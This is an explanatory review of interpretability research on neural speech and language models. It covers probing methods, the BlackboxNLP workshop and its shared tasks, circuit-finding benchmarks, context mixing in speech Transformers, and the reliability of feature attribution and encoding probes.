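In *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi addressed that problem, which had already been raised at the 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop. They compared diagnostic classifiers with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that correlates two sets of similarities. If pairs of utterances with similar phonemes also have similar representations, the network presumably encodes phonemes. To measure how similar the phonemes of two whole utterances were, they counted the edits needed to turn one phoneme string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string, and subtracted the result from 1. "Be" and "me" have two phonemes each and differ in one, so their similarity is 0.5.

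They applied both methods at two scales:

| | A single moment | A whole utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | Predicts the phoneme at that moment | Predicts which phonemes occur in the utterance |
| Similarity analysis | Tests whether moments with the same phoneme look alike | Tests whether utterances with similar phoneme strings look alike |

Chrupała and colleagues analysed three networks, each both after training and with its initial random connections. The first was a visually grounded model with four recurrent layers, this time trained on human speech. The second had nearly the same design but learned to transcribe speech. The third also learned to transcribe speech, but it was a Transformer, a type of network without recurrent layers.

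The usual method of applying a classifier to single moments barely distinguished the trained versions of the two recurrent networks from the random ones. A random recurrent layer still mixes features of the current moment with traces of earlier moments, and each further layer mixes them again, which apparently makes phonemes easier for the classifier to decode. In the random Transformer, which lacks this local connection between moments, phonemes did not become easier to decode in higher layers. Similarity analysis of single moments was no better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones, because the correlations were low for both.

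For whole utterances, both methods clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones. Captions with similar wording tend to belong to similar pictures, which could have confounded the result for the grounded model. But the link between representations and phoneme strings persisted when the researchers controlled for picture similarity.

Chrupała and colleagues tentatively recommended that researchers use more than one method, analyze whole utterances as well as single moments, and always report results for an untrained network. They write that if they had used only the single-moment classifier, they would have concluded that training had only a weak effect on how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

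Part of the improvement between the input and the first recurrent layers in the 2017 results might therefore have appeared without any training. The decline in the upper layers is harder to explain that way, because phonemes became easier to decode towards the top of the random recurrent networks of 2020. The peak also does not seem to occur at the same depth in every model. In the grounded model of 2020, phonemes were clearest in the third and fourth of its four recurrent layers. That model differed from the 2017 one in both its design and its use of human speech, so it is unclear which difference moved the peak.

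### How researchers probe speech models now

Most research on speech representations now concerns larger networks such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn from audio alone by predicting hidden stretches of a recording. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of both networks at many points from training step 100 to step 650,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score for identifying phonemes rose from about 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. The best score for detecting boundaries between phonemes was already at least 0.65 after 100 steps and rose only to 0.76 and 0.79. Training therefore mainly improved the identification of phonemes, since their boundaries could be detected almost from the start. The layer with the best phoneme score moved higher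 during training, and it did so again when they repeated the test with a linear probe to check the classifier.

A probe that recognises words might be using only the phonemes. To test this, Huo and Dunbar subtracted from each representation roughly the average for its phoneme before probing for words. In the best layers of both networks, the probe still identified the word a little over 90% of the time.

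Other researchers change the representations and observe the effect. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, found that subtracting the representation of [t] from that of [d] gives a direction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds. Adding this direction to [p] gives approximately [b]. When they added a voicing direction to a recording's representation and converted the result back into sound, acoustic measurements of voicing changed with the amount added. Such interventions are still less common for speech than for text, according to *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026).

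## The BlackboxNLP workshop and later work on interpreting networks

### The first workshop

Doubts about what a successful diagnostic classifier proves had already come up at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which Alishahi and Chrupała organised with Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University. The workshop took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018, according to its proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018). EMNLP is a large conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. In their report on the workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) write that neural networks had made language technology more accurate but harder to understand. They wanted to bring together people from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience who were trying to find out what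 happens inside the networks. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people at the conference signed up for the workshop.

In one of the four main themes, researchers changed a network's input and measured the effect on its performance. One team found that removing punctuation did more harm to neural parsers, which work out a sentence's grammatical structure, than to the previous generation of parsers.

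Other researchers tried to decode linguistic information from representations, often with diagnostic classifiers. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for a study of how a network that predicts words tracks whether a verb should be singular or plural. When their classifier got this wrong, they adjusted the network's internal state to make the classifier more likely to be right, and the network's predictions also improved. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone because it suggests that the network uses the information.

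Other researchers designed networks to be easier to understand, but this did not always work. Hao and colleagues gave networks an external memory that people can inspect, but a network with a good internal memory made little use of the external one. The remaining theme was simplified or artificial languages. Two teams trained recurrent networks to match opening and closing brackets. The networks handled short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in their training data.

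At the workshop, Poerner and colleagues presented a study of Imaginet, the network that Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi had trained on captions and photographs. They generated the word sequences that most strongly activated its units. Their results confirmed an earlier finding by Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi that Imaginet's word-predicting pathway is more sensitive to function words, such as "the" and "of", than its picture-predicting pathway is.

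Alishahi also helped to organise the third edition, held online in 2020. The *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2020) list her as an editor with Chrupała, Yonatan Belinkov, Dieuwke Hupkes, Yuval Pinter and Hassan Sajjad. She is not among the editors of the *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2019) or of the 2025 volume, which her doctoral student Mohebbi co-edited.

### The organisers' views in 2019

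The three organisers' main concern about the field in the 2019 report was that researchers did not agree on how to evaluate methods of analysis. In many submissions, researchers checked only whether the results looked plausible and matched what people already believed. Alishahi and her colleagues accepted this as a first step but wanted quantitative tests as well.

Some teams had asked people to rate a method's explanations of a network's decisions. The organisers saw a problem with this too, because an explanation can seem reasonable to people without identifying what caused the decision. If a network labelled a film review as negative and a method highlighted the word "boring", people would approve of the explanation even if the network had relied on the review's length.

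Alishahi and colleagues were also cautious about diagnostic classifiers because of a result that Zhang and Bowman presented at the workshop. Classifiers could predict words' grammatical categories quite accurately from the states of a network with random connections. Zhang and Bowman attributed this to information about nearby words that remains in those states. If a state identifies the word "dog", a classifier can learn from its labelled examples that "dog" is a noun. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that a classifier's success does not automatically prove that a network has learned syntax.

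The organisers also asked for more standard datasets and for shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem and compare results. They hoped more neuroscientists would join, after Leila Wehbe gave an invited talk on using neural networks to model language in the brain. They treated interpretability as a scientific problem. Neither their report nor Alishahi's Tilburg University profile contains a position on AI risk, safety or regulation.

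### Progress since 2019

The workshop began to meet the wish for shared tasks in 2020 with what its organisers called a shared interpretation mission. One paper from it, on a software library for analysing networks' activations, earned a demonstration slot. A much more formal competition followed in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods. The task used the benchmark from *MIB*, which Mueller and colleagues (2025) had created to give the field lasting standards.

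In one track, teams looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a certain behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit C, the benchmark replaces the activity of everything outside it with the activity from a different input, and then calculates

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

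Here m measures how much higher the network scores the correct answer than the one that would be correct for the other input. N is the whole network and ∅ is an empty circuit. If f is 1, m is the same for the circuit as for the whole network.

The benchmark calculates f for nine circuit sizes and turns the results into two scores. One rewards high values of f, and the other penalises any distance from 1. A circuit can do well on the first and badly on the second, because leaving out components that work against the right answer can make it perform better than the whole network. If m is 0 for the empty circuit, 4 for the network and 6 for the circuit, f is 1.5, which improves the first score and worsens the second.

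Arad and colleagues found no clear winner in the competition because the best method depended on the measure. Mondorf and colleagues combined several existing methods, while Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections whose effect was sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the combined method did better on the first measure (2.43 against 1.89), and Nikankin and colleagues' method did slightly better on the second, where lower is better (0.02 against 0.03).

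The other track covered causal variables, such as the carried 1 in "12 + 9". Teams have to find where a network stores the variable, and they are tested on whether changing the stored value changes the answer as arithmetic predicts. When Mueller and colleagues first ran this benchmark, the features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting representations into interpretable parts, did no better than the network's individual units.

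Both tracks address the organisers' objection to merely plausible explanations, because a method scores well only if changing the parts it identifies has the predicted effect on the network's behaviour. But the competition covered only a few short tasks in text models with at most 8 billion parameters, and it included no speech models.

There is still no general agreement on how to evaluate interpretability analyses. BlackboxNLP's 2026 *Call for Papers* announced a special track on whether such analyses are reproducible and reliable, with a challenge to reproduce earlier results. The question of how to assess what representations and computations models learn appears on the workshop's 2026 website in almost the same words as in the introduction to the 2020 proceedings.

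At the 2020 workshop, Idan Blank of UCLA gave a keynote on using the brain to understand language models and language models to understand the brain. The 2026 call lists analysis techniques from neuroscience as a topic. Alishahi and her colleagues have used such techniques, including the similarity analysis in their 2020 comparison of methods. This shows that researchers have adopted methods from neuroscience, but not that more neuroscientists now attend the workshop.

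### Homophones in speech transformers

Much of Alishahi's recent work is part of InDeep, a consortium funded by the Dutch Research Council that connects her group with researchers in Amsterdam, Groningen and Nijmegen. InDeep's 2025 publications include work on word stress in speech models, machine translation and guitar chords.

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), by Mohebbi, Chrupała, Willem Zuidema and Alishahi, applied methods for analysing text models to speech models. It won an outstanding paper award at EMNLP that year. In context mixing, each layer of a Transformer updates its representation of every piece of the input with information from the other pieces. In a speech model, the pieces are frames, which are short slices of the recording. A word in this study lasted 19 frames on average.

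Each frame has a value vector, a list of numbers that it contributes to the others. The layer multiplies these vectors by attention weights and adds them up. A large weight on a vector of tiny numbers has little effect, so the weights alone don't measure how much each frame contributes. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds only 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1 adds 0.2.

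Earlier in 2023, Mohebbi and the same three colleagues had therefore proposed Value Zeroing, another measure for text models. It sets one word's value vectors to zero and measures how much another word's representation changes. Unlike the weights, it reflects all the computation in the layer.

To check such a measure, researchers need a case where they already know which word should matter, and French spelling provides one. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), the plural "livres" sounds the same as the singular "livre", but the article "les" sounds different from the singular "le". A program that transcribes the sentence correctly must therefore rely on "les" to add the final -s to "livres".

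Mohebbi and colleagues took 1,000 such recordings from a public collection of French speech, choosing only those in which all five of their models transcribed both words correctly. Two of the models, from the wav2vec 2.0 family, have only an encoder, which processes the sound, and a simple output layer that converts the result into letters. The other three are versions of Whisper, which also has a decoder that writes the transcript piece by piece, using both the encoder's output and the text it has already written.

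In the encoder-only models, the article contributed strongly to the noun's representation in the middle layers, where diagnostic classifiers also abruptly became much better at telling singular from plural. In Whisper's encoder, the article contributed little more than in an untrained network, except in a few upper layers. Most of the mixing happened in the decoder, between the noun and the written article. The raw attention weights were nearly uniform and showed little of this.

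Classifiers were almost perfect on Whisper's decoder, but they also did very well on a decoder with random connections. The written forms "livre" and "livres" are different, so a classifier only has to recognise the word. The workshop's organisers had described the same problem in 2019.

The researchers then removed the article and measured how much each model's confidence in the correct noun fell. Silencing the article in the recording made the encoder-only models much less confident but hardly affected Whisper. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when they left the recording intact and blanked out the article in its transcript. This is the most convincing part of the study because it tests what the models depend on and needs neither a measure of mixing nor a classifier.

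The result applies to sentences with one decisive clue, and Mohebbi and colleagues say that cases with several clues, which may agree or conflict, still need testing. All five models were built for transcription. Because the researchers kept only correct transcriptions, the study does not explain what goes wrong when a model picks the wrong form.

Text-to-speech systems have the opposite problem, since they have to produce pauses and intonation that the text does not always mark. In *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Pouw, Alishahi and Zuidema (2025) tested these systems on sentences that are easy to misread, such as "While Anna dressed the baby slept". The systems often needed a comma to put the break in the right place, though in simpler sentences they also used the grammatical structure. Further training on sentences without these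 commas made their intonation reflect the structure better.

### Finding the part of a recording that mattered

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a network's decision. They might highlight a word in a text, but in a recording they have to score thousands of tiny slices of sound. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, including Alishahi and Chrupała, examined whether such methods produce the same results when repeated.

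They trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each of three tasks, changing only the random starting point. The tasks were to recognise a speaker's gender, identify which of 40 people was speaking, and work out the action, object and location in a spoken command. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on average. For each pair of networks, Shen and colleagues took the 20% of a recording that a method ranked as most important for each network and calculated how much the two selections overlapped. Random selections would overlap by about 20%.

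Of the four methods, Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent, but for most tasks its overlap was below 50%. LIME, another widely used method, was barely above chance on short slices. Averaging the scores over whole words did not help. Agreement was acceptable only when the researchers removed whole words from the input and measured the effect, and only for spoken commands. Unlike a voice, which is recognisable throughout a recording, a command depends on a few specific words.

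These figures measure the reliability of the methods only if all nine networks rely on the same parts of the recording. Shen and colleagues assume that they do, because the networks gave nearly identical answers. But if several parts of a recording identify the speaker equally well, two accurate networks could use different parts, and a perfect method would report different parts for each. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the networks rather than the methods. Even high agreement would not show that a method is accurate, since it could be consistently wrong.

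### Reversing the direction of the probe

A diagnostic classifier also does not measure how much of a representation a property accounts for. A classifier applied to wav2vec 2.0 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so these accuracies do not show that the speaker accounts for more of the representation.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), again including Alishahi and Chrupała, propose an "encoding probe" that works in the other direction, using a form of linear regression to predict the network's representation from known properties of the speech. This approach is standard in neuroscience. The properties are basic acoustics such as pitch, the speech sounds, the speaker, the words and the syntax. The researchers measure the share of variation in the representation that the probe leaves unexplained,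 then remove one set of properties, refit the probe and see how much this share increases.

Suppose the full probe leaves 60% unexplained, and this rises to 66% without the speech sounds and to 62% without the speaker. The speech sounds then contribute 6 points beyond everything else and the speaker contributes 2, on the same scale. The method also helps with properties that overlap. If syntax only seemed to matter because certain words tend to be nouns or verbs, removing it would make no difference as long as the words remained.

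Shen and colleagues used about 230,000 frames from English audiobooks. In the standard wav2vec 2.0 and in a version trained to transcribe speech, the speaker contributed less than either the acoustics or the speech sounds, even though speakers were easy to identify. Without the speaker's identity, the probe explained almost none of the variation in the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers. A classifier could still identify speech sounds from those layers at a rate well above chance, so a property can be decodable while making up a negligible part of the representation.

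Syntax made its own contribution in both speech networks tested for it and in BERT, a text model, although words contributed more in all three. This partly resolves a doubt from 2023, when Shen, Alishahi, Arianna Bisazza and Chrupała detected syntax in speech networks but warned that their probe might only be detecting information about words.

The ranking of properties is less certain than these comparisons suggest, because a set of properties can score higher just by being larger or more detailed. The probe also controls only for the properties the researchers include. The word information, for instance, does not change with context, so some of the contribution attributed to syntax could come from aspects of meaning that do. Shen and colleagues stress that the method finds statistical associations and not causes. To find out whether a network uses what it encodes, researchers have to intervene,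 as Mohebbi and colleagues did when they silenced the French articles.
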